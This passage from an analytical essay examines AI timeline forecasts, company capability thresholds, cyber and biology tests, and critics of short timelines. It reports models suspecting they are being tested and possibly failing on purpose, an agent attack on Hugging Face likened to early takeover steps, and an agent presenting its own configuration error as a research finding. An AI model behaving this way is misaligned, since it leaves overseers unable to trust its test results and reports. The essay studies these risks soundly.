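In December 2025 the group replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario. The new model uses the growth of computing power, the number of human researchers and the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate how much AI adds to two parts of research: coding and "research taste", which is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all of a leading project's programmers. The next is an AI that also has the research taste of the best human researchers, followed by superintelligence.

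The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original had, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. METR's study bears directly on this estimate. If Anthropic's pace has really doubled while people still direct the work, the original model may have been more accurate on this point.

The group's forecasts moved earlier again in the first quarter of 2026, when coding agents improved faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both medians moved by about a year and a half, but they were still two years apart even though the two men used the same model.

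Other estimates show how much the date depends on the assumptions. In February 2026 Kwa built a simpler version of the model with only eight adjustable numbers, which put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. After METR's study, Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data instead. Mowshowitz quotes him as finding that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI has also set a target of having an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028.

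### The argument about the curve

The most detailed criticism of the original AI 2027 model came from a physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). It concerned the curve used to extend METR's time horizon. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Here is how that compares with steady growth if the first doubling takes six months:

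| Doublings of the time horizon | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 53 months |
| 40 | 240 months | 59 months |
| No limit | never | 60 months |

The shrinking times add up to 60 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon after five years. The starting point has little effect on the forecast date. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, reaching a given target might take 20 doublings instead of 10. That would delay the date by five years under steady growth but only 14 months on the accelerating curve. Titotal objected that the forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, which past data didn't support.

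Results later in 2025 seemed to support the criticism. In August, *tdko's shortform* pointed out that, on the accelerating curve, AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year. At that success rate, GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 27 in December. But the record then rose quickly, passing three hours by May 2026, which is most of the way to the curve's level for the end of 2025.

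Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical corrections but defended the shape of the curve, which he said had always rested mainly on reasoning about how AI develops rather than on a simple fit to the data. Going from one-month to two-month tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can manage a month-long project already knows how to plan, check progress and recover from mistakes. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would also have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI will ever exist, the curve must bend upwards at some point.

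That is a fair argument that steady exponential growth in the horizon can't continue until human-level AI. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. It is also partly about how the horizon measures ability, since the horizon could shoot upwards even if AI improved at a constant rate. The feedback from AI research is a separate reason for acceleration, and a forecaster who has already bent the curve to account for that feedback shouldn't bend it again for the same reason.

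### Six weeks' delay

The same kind of model can estimate what a slowdown would achieve. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

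The delay is therefore only about 5 to 7% as effective as its length suggests. One reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the postponed model may be trained with better methods. Another is that its competitors keep working too, and one of them may reach a dangerous level first. The estimate leaves out any gains in Anthropic's security, which were the purpose of the delay.

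Amodei also said that, to limit this feedback, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the longer wait had applied in 2026, Anthropic could not have used Model 2, which finished training in July, for such research until September or October, when it was finishing Model 4.

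## How anyone would know that a threshold had been crossed

Experts disagree about what AI can do today, as well as what it will do later. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the company's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Neither statement gives a date for the crossing. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

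### What counts as a threshold

Companies describe most of their thresholds in words rather than test scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the rare specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

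The threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic sees AI improving twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, or expects it to. Automation must plausibly account for much of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

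Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, normally grows by a factor of 9 each year. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year, not 18.

A model could cross a cyber threshold under OpenAI's rules without crossing any threshold under Anthropic's. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, while OpenAI rates models as High or Critical in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, High meant that a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical meant that it could open up new ones. Google DeepMind has its own "Critical Capability Levels", according to the Longterm Wiki.

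### From a test score to a verdict

Nobody can ethically let a student try to make a biological weapon to see whether an AI model helps, so companies use substitutes, such as written questions about virology or experiments in which beginners attempt harmless versions of the work. A model that fails an easy substitute probably can't help with the real thing, but one that passes might still be little use in a laboratory. Once models pass these tests, a company can often say only that it can't rule the danger out.

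Since October 2024 Anthropic has asked for an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that was far from the thresholds or, if the next level of safeguards was in place, one that had passed a threshold. Today Anthropic's experts draft a risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

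"We can't rule it out" may describe a low probability. Suppose some safeguards cost $10 million and the catastrophe they guard against would cost $10 billion. The safeguards are worth having if they reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A company that turned them on for that reason wouldn't be claiming that its model was probably dangerous.

### Biological weapons

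In 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could rule out the danger. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. These include programs that screen for dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around those programs, and better security against theft of the model. OpenAI had placed its o3 and o4-mini models below its High capability threshold, but released later models with extra protections.

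By November 2026 OpenAI was more definite, determining that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol, met its High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to the safety document Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He notes that scores had fallen slightly on the tests for that level and risen slightly on the harder tests for the Critical level. He doubts that the models meet the Critical threshold for biology, but isn't sure.

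The evidence from 2025 conflicts. o3 outscored expert virologists on a written test, but AI gave beginners no measurable help in Active Site's laboratory trial. Whether AI had crossed the lower biological threshold by then depends on which result better predicts what an attacker could do. The trial is more direct evidence about beginners, but the models it tested are now more than a year old.

### Cyberattacks

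Cyber ability is easier to test, because an AI system can carry out a real attack on an imitation network. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network, and the institute then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a way in.

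The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for cybersecurity.

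The institute tested the models without their usual safeguards, on a simulated network that nobody was defending. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he said that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The evidence of a dangerous capability is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, though it doesn't show how much damage attackers will do.

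### AI research

People who had seen much of the same evidence reached different verdicts on Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold within a few days.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's revised share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
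| 5 November | METR | The company's July models may plausibly have crossed it |
| Early November | Ajeya Cotra of METR | The threshold appears to have been crossed already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second revision of the prospectus | The company has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

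Cotra wasn't on the team that studied Anthropic. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, she based her conclusion on her colleagues' report and the wording of the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking those models hadn't crossed the threshold.

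The measurements can't settle the disagreement. METR's range for how much progress had sped up includes the threshold. METR also calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a factor of 1.97. That is "less than a factor of 2", but people who read only the public report wouldn't have known how close it was. The comparison also requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

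Under Anthropic's own rules, the threshold has counted as crossed since 10 November, because the rules include expected acceleration. Whether AI had already doubled the pace by then is still uncertain. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it removed its forecasts, along with other material, from METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

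OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't meet it. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so a verdict from one company doesn't confirm a verdict from the other.

### Why tests can mislead

A test stops being useful when models pass all of it. Zero Energy gave no early warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded when it finished. It also can't show how much better the next model is. A model that succeeds only 80% of the time would still get 12 successes out of 12 about once in every 15 sets of attempts. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" in this way, and it became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

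Testers can also underestimate a model by using it badly. Results depend heavily on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a long task. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes scaffolding as a key factor in recent progress. Time limits matter too. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution to Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so testers who stopped every attempt after five hours would have recorded 12 failures. The AI Security Institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

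Outsiders often can't test the strongest models, such as the unreleased ones behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But it may not decide this until well after the model gains the ability that makes it riskier.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour. Anthropic counted only tests in which the model's internal signals suggested that this awareness had influenced a choice, and found this in 43% of tests of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of tests of Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*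 (2026), cheema objects that the company doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 tests. If it would behave the same way outside a test, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 96 of those cases and behaved well only because of that, only the other four are useful, and four good results are compatible with a model that misbehaves half the time. This is the worst case, because a model that suspects a test may well have behaved the same without the suspicion.

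A model that suspects it is being tested can't break into a network merely by pretending to be capable, so successes on tests of ability, like those on Zero Energy, still count. But it could fail on purpose, which makes low scores less reassuring.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Accidents can reveal abilities too, but observers disagree about what the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed.

At a conference covered by Egan in *Godfather of AI*, Hinton called that month's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic "somewhat scary", and expected smarter systems to have more complex intentions and a greater ability to escape control. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, thought the agents were "amoral" rather than evil, and were just trying to complete their goals. Also at the conference, Fei-Fei Li, another leading computer scientist, objected to "fear-mongering"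 about AI in general. Christiano, by contrast, thought the incidents closely resembled the early stages of a takeover attempt.

Goertzel could be right about the agents' motives and Hinton could still be right to worry, because an organisation can suffer the same damage whether or not its attacker understands that it is doing wrong. The attack is good evidence that AI has crossed some cyber threshold, but weaker evidence about whether AI systems would try to take control from people.

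### Rules that need no date

A company that can't predict when a danger will arrive can still decide in advance what to do when a test detects it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed such policies with METR in 2023, describes the original idea, which was that a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with a certain capability unless certain safeguards were in place.

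For the rule to work, tests must be frequent enough to catch the change. If an ability doubles every d months and tests are g months apart, then between two tests it grows by a factor of:

2^(g/d)

If a capability doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A model just below the threshold at one test could be followed by one at nearly three times the threshold at the next.

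| Months between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 16 times |

A safety margin allows for this growth by requiring action before AI reaches the dangerous level. It must also cover the time needed to prepare safeguards. If that takes s months, the margin should be at least:

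2^((g + s)/d)

If a company tests every six months and needs three months to prepare, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the margin is a factor of about 4.8. If a time horizon of 100 hours were dangerous, the company would need to act at 21 hours, or at 12.5 hours if the doubling time were three months.

Measurement errors require a further margin. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.5 times the central estimate. An error that large would use up the whole margin in the example.

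Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced this with informal estimates of how much its models would improve, explaining that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a good reason to doubt the number six, but it doesn't justify a smaller buffer.

In the same revision, Anthropic raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also required a new assessment whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold. A fixed interval becomes riskier when progress speeds up, whereas a trigger based on computing power leads to earlier assessments. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases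 a significantly more capable model.

These rules still require a forecast, because choosing a margin means assuming a growth rate. But the forecast only has to cover the next six to nine months instead of the next ten years.

### Acting too early or too late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Those who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

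The biological safeguards of 2025 are an example of acting early. Given the results of the later trial with beginners, they may not have been necessary yet. They were still a reasonable precaution, because a false alarm does far less harm than a biological attack and the companies didn't have the trial's results when they decided.

Waiting for benchmark scores to reveal an acceleration in AI research is dangerous, because by the time they show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. Anthropic has told investors that in the past it failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Counting expected progress lets the company act sooner, but outsiders can't check the forecasts it relies on.

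### Who sets the thresholds

Companies write, and can change, the thresholds that are supposed to restrain them. Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two in March 2025, then revised it again in April and July 2026. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's earlier policy had committed it to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't automatically stop development, though Anthropic still promises to delay it in some circumstances,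 for example if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

In July 2026 Anthropic made its "dramatic acceleration" threshold harder to meet by deciding that a steady or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Four months later it declared that it had met the threshold anyway, but it did so in a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website.

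In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws to govern risk assessments, outside testing and the pace of development. He thinks self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and to block companies from training or releasing models above them without matching improvements in safety. He didn't propose specific thresholds.

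An agency would have less reason to set a convenient threshold, but it would face the same problems with testing. The AI Security Institute has no models to sell, but it still expected Zero Energy to last until 2027.

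## The case for later dates

Jensen Huang gave little reasoning about how AI will develop when he attacked Hinton, but other critics of short timelines have explained why they expect a longer wait. Their arguments don't all concern the same event, so a good reason to expect slow change in offices may not apply to AI cyberattacks.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for later dates in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, and people take much longer to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them.

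Narayanan gave the example of factories in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Owners who simply swapped their steam engines for electric generators were disappointed. It took 40 years to develop a better approach, which was to send power wherever a machine needed it and rearrange the whole factory as an assembly line. Narayanan thinks the equivalent reorganisation for AI has hardly begun, even in software companies.

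Programmers also have to decide what to build, and then test, maintain and take responsibility for the result. He estimated that writing the code was only about a third of the job. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast. Translators are a more extreme case. Nearly a decade ago, AI could translate almost as well as they could, yet about as many people still work as translators.

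His team also found that over roughly two years of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. A business could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

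This is a strong argument about jobs and productivity, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it doesn't cover deliberate misuse. They note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had agreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's economic effects so far look normal. But he didn't think its risks were normal, partly because even developers can't foresee them.

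Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that early internet worms gave attackers the advantage for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. They want governments to strengthen those defences instead of restricting AI models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. If they are right about that gap, a dangerous hacking ability will spread soon after it first appears, which is a reason to prepare early.

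On loss of control, Narayanan thinks people can refuse to let AI own and run companies, and that letting it do so would be a disaster whatever its goals were. The best counterargument is the July attack on Hugging Face, because it began in an internal test, before anyone had to decide where to deploy the agents.

Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's report that its research hasn't sped up fits the framework better than METR's findings at Anthropic do. Even if AI does start improving itself, Narayanan doesn't expect sudden mass unemployment, because AI can't solve every problem inside a laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials.

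*At a glance*, a list of essays by Narayanan and Kapoor, summarises a related claim from May 2025 that no level of AI ability will lead to sudden impacts. This is plausible for the economy as a whole, but less so for a particular target. OpenAI's models went straight from never solving the Zero Energy test to solving it reliably, so a company with similar defences could become vulnerable with one new model.

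### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on a different kind of AI, which learns how the physical world behaves. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that language models lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.

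LeCun has also argued that small errors add up, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task that one mistake ruins. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. On this view, language models should be very bad at long tasks.

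LeCun's argument assumes that the model can never notice and fix a mistake. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If each line had even a one in a million chance of containing a permanent mistake, the chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 24 million. But the proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so errors can be found and fixed before the proof is finished. LeCun's argument is still a good reason for caution about long tasks where nothing reliably exposes errors.

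*Reasoning* is the item on his list that has held up worst. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 papers that solved or made progress on 372 families of open mathematical problems, according to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* OpenAI and then Anthropic also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow. OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was a conjecture about how slow any method of solving certain logic puzzles must be, and researchers had long used it to argue that other problems were hard.

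The results also count against Narayanan's view in July that language models were "nowhere close" to the moments of insight in which scientists connect seemingly unrelated fields. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. In October he still didn't expect a proof before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Alpöge contributed to the insight by steering Claude towards combining two ideas from a simpler problem. But in the letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

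Tao complained afterwards that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Tao's objection is serious if the purpose of mathematics is understanding, but the prediction that AI would be unable to solve such problems was still wrong.

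A narrower sceptical claim still stands. Narayanan had argued that AI is much better at tasks with a clear test of success, and a proof in Lean is an ideal example. Understanding AI suggests that the skills needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Breaking into a computer network is also easy to test, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so this limit offers little protection against cyberattacks.

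AI agents' difficulty with open-ended work could still slow down the automation of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues summarised the outcome in the title of an August article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents were bad at abandoning dead ends. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their automated reviewers, according to R&D World. Two agents each spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets, and one of those declared its project finished seven hours early, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the work. Another, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it couldn't use.

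Two papers are a small sample, and the companies have released better models since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write a basic operating system that runs on a laptop. This is far better planning than LeCun's criticism would suggest, although software gives a model constant feedback about whether its plan is working.

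His claim about the *physical world* is weaker than it was, but not refuted. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. It beat most systems designed specifically to control robots, though it wasn't explicitly trained on the tasks. But real objects slip, break and obstruct a robot in more ways than simulated ones.

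LeCun's criticism holds up best on *memory*. Narayanan pointed out in July that a person can sleep on a problem and come back with a better way of thinking about it, while today's AI can't improve its internal picture of a problem like that. A model can keep notes, but reading them isn't the same as having learned. This could delay AI that matches people at every job, especially jobs that take months to learn, but an intrusion that takes 15 hours doesn't require that kind of memory.

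### Self-driving cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, has criticised technology forecasts for years. His favourite example is the self-driving car. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), he quotes a list of promises by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla.

| Year | What Musk promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Complete autonomy by 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
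| 2016 | A Tesla that drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | It hadn't happened by May 2019 |
| 2017 | Passengers could safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Sleeping in one was still dangerous in 2019 |
| 2019 | A million cars on the road in 2020 that need no attention from the driver | Tesla had no driverless taxis at the end of 2020 |

Brooks had publicly predicted that last zero. A taxi counted only if it had no safety driver, accepted members of the public and shared ordinary streets with other traffic. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and later expanded to several other cities. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat.

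Driverless taxis arrived later than promised and only in limited areas. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless car project, once hoped that they would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driving licence. By 2019 he expected small services within five years, which proved right, and a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) explains how a technology can arrive late despite rapid progress. Each solution reveals a new problem, so the remaining work seems to grow. Engineers have to teach a driverless car to stay in its lane before they can find out how it handles windblown rubbish, and they have to solve that before it can cover enough miles to meet many fire crews. By 2023, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, but one had recently driven into wet concrete.

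The essay predicted that AGI would follow the same pattern, noting that the tests AI was then passing needed only a few minutes of work in a single pass. That limit no longer holds, since METR's best measured time horizon had reached about 16 hours by May 2026. The general point still applies, because researchers can't list problems that they will discover only after solving the current ones.

Brooks draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that AGI should be able to do whatever a person can, including drive, so it can't arrive before a car that can drive anywhere. He takes Urmson's 30 to 50 years as the wait for such a car, which, counting from 2019, rules out AGI before 2049. His logic is sound if the definition of AGI includes driving, but LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and an AI system could break into a power company without being able to drive. The wait for such a car could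 also be shorter if AI speeds up the engineering.

Self-driving cars are a poor precedent for attacks for another reason. A car that makes one fatal mistake in 10,000 trips isn't safe enough for the public, but a hacker whose attack fails can try again. The precedent fits best where mistakes do serious harm and someone is held responsible for them, as in medicine.

Brooks was right about Tesla over about 19 months, which is little support for his much longer forecast about AGI. In Martin Ford's 2018 book, he gave 2200 as his date for AGI, and he later said he should have chosen 2300. The average answer in the book, among the 18 people who gave a date, was 2099.

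### Doing the work at Epoch AI

Benchmarks usually consist of tasks that are easy to grade, which also limits what METR's time horizon can show about real jobs. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tried to get closer to real work by testing models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

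In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But Hong reported that none of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

An AI that scores 82% may be less than 82% of the way to automation, because the requirements it meets may be the easier ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of its test runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who missed the mistake could have published a false result.

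No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always appear to fail at everything on the list.

Anthropic's best model scored 17 points higher than the version before it, and another gain of that size would take it to 99%. But OpenAI's best model scored no higher than its previous version, and the last few points may be the hardest to gain.

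Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, is more impressed by the new model. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. When he asked it to start a business that would make $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a service for equipment sales staff. He thinks its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. He acknowledges that his definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

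Mollick and Epoch could both be right, because an AI's work can be impressive and still need correction. The need for correction is a good reason to expect companies to keep their staff for a while. It also makes AI research harder to automate fully, because a system would have to notice when its own experiment had gone wrong. It matters less for speeding up research, since most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI that people were directing and checking.

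### Limits on computing power

AI companies have improved their models partly by using more chips each year, and they can't keep adding chips at the same rate forever. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

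Money is one limit. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, companies that want to buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year would have to spend about 1.8 times as much each year. An industry that spent $300 billion in the first year would need more than $5 trillion in the sixth, and investors would want to see enormous revenue long before then. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that businesses will adopt AI slowly, that revenue may not come in time, so slow adoption could delay AI's abilities as well as its effects.

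Companies also need buildings, electricity and people. The number of data centres under construction in North America rose 25% in the year to the first half of 2026. In TechRadar's *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (2026), 53% of operators reported difficulty filling jobs, up from 46% a year earlier. Staff with electrical skills were among the hardest to find. Shortages like these delay particular sites, but we can't tell from them when total growth will stop.

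Even a complete stop in the growth of computing power might not delay AI for long. By the estimate cited earlier, better algorithms alone would double time horizons about every 285 days. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, AI would reach a time horizon of one work-month in about January 2029 instead of the summer of 2027. If computing power grew at half its usual exponential rate, the delay would be about five months. These figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. The delay would be longer if researchers couldn't get enough chips to test their ideas.

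Slower growth in chip sales doesn't necessarily slow AI progress. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled after sales growth had fallen well below its 2023 rate, without faster growth in the company's training compute.

A shortage would matter most for dangers that require many AI systems working at once, such as an automated research laboratory with a million workers. A single attack needs far less capacity, as the $168 break-ins to the British test network showed. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though it expects that pace to slow.
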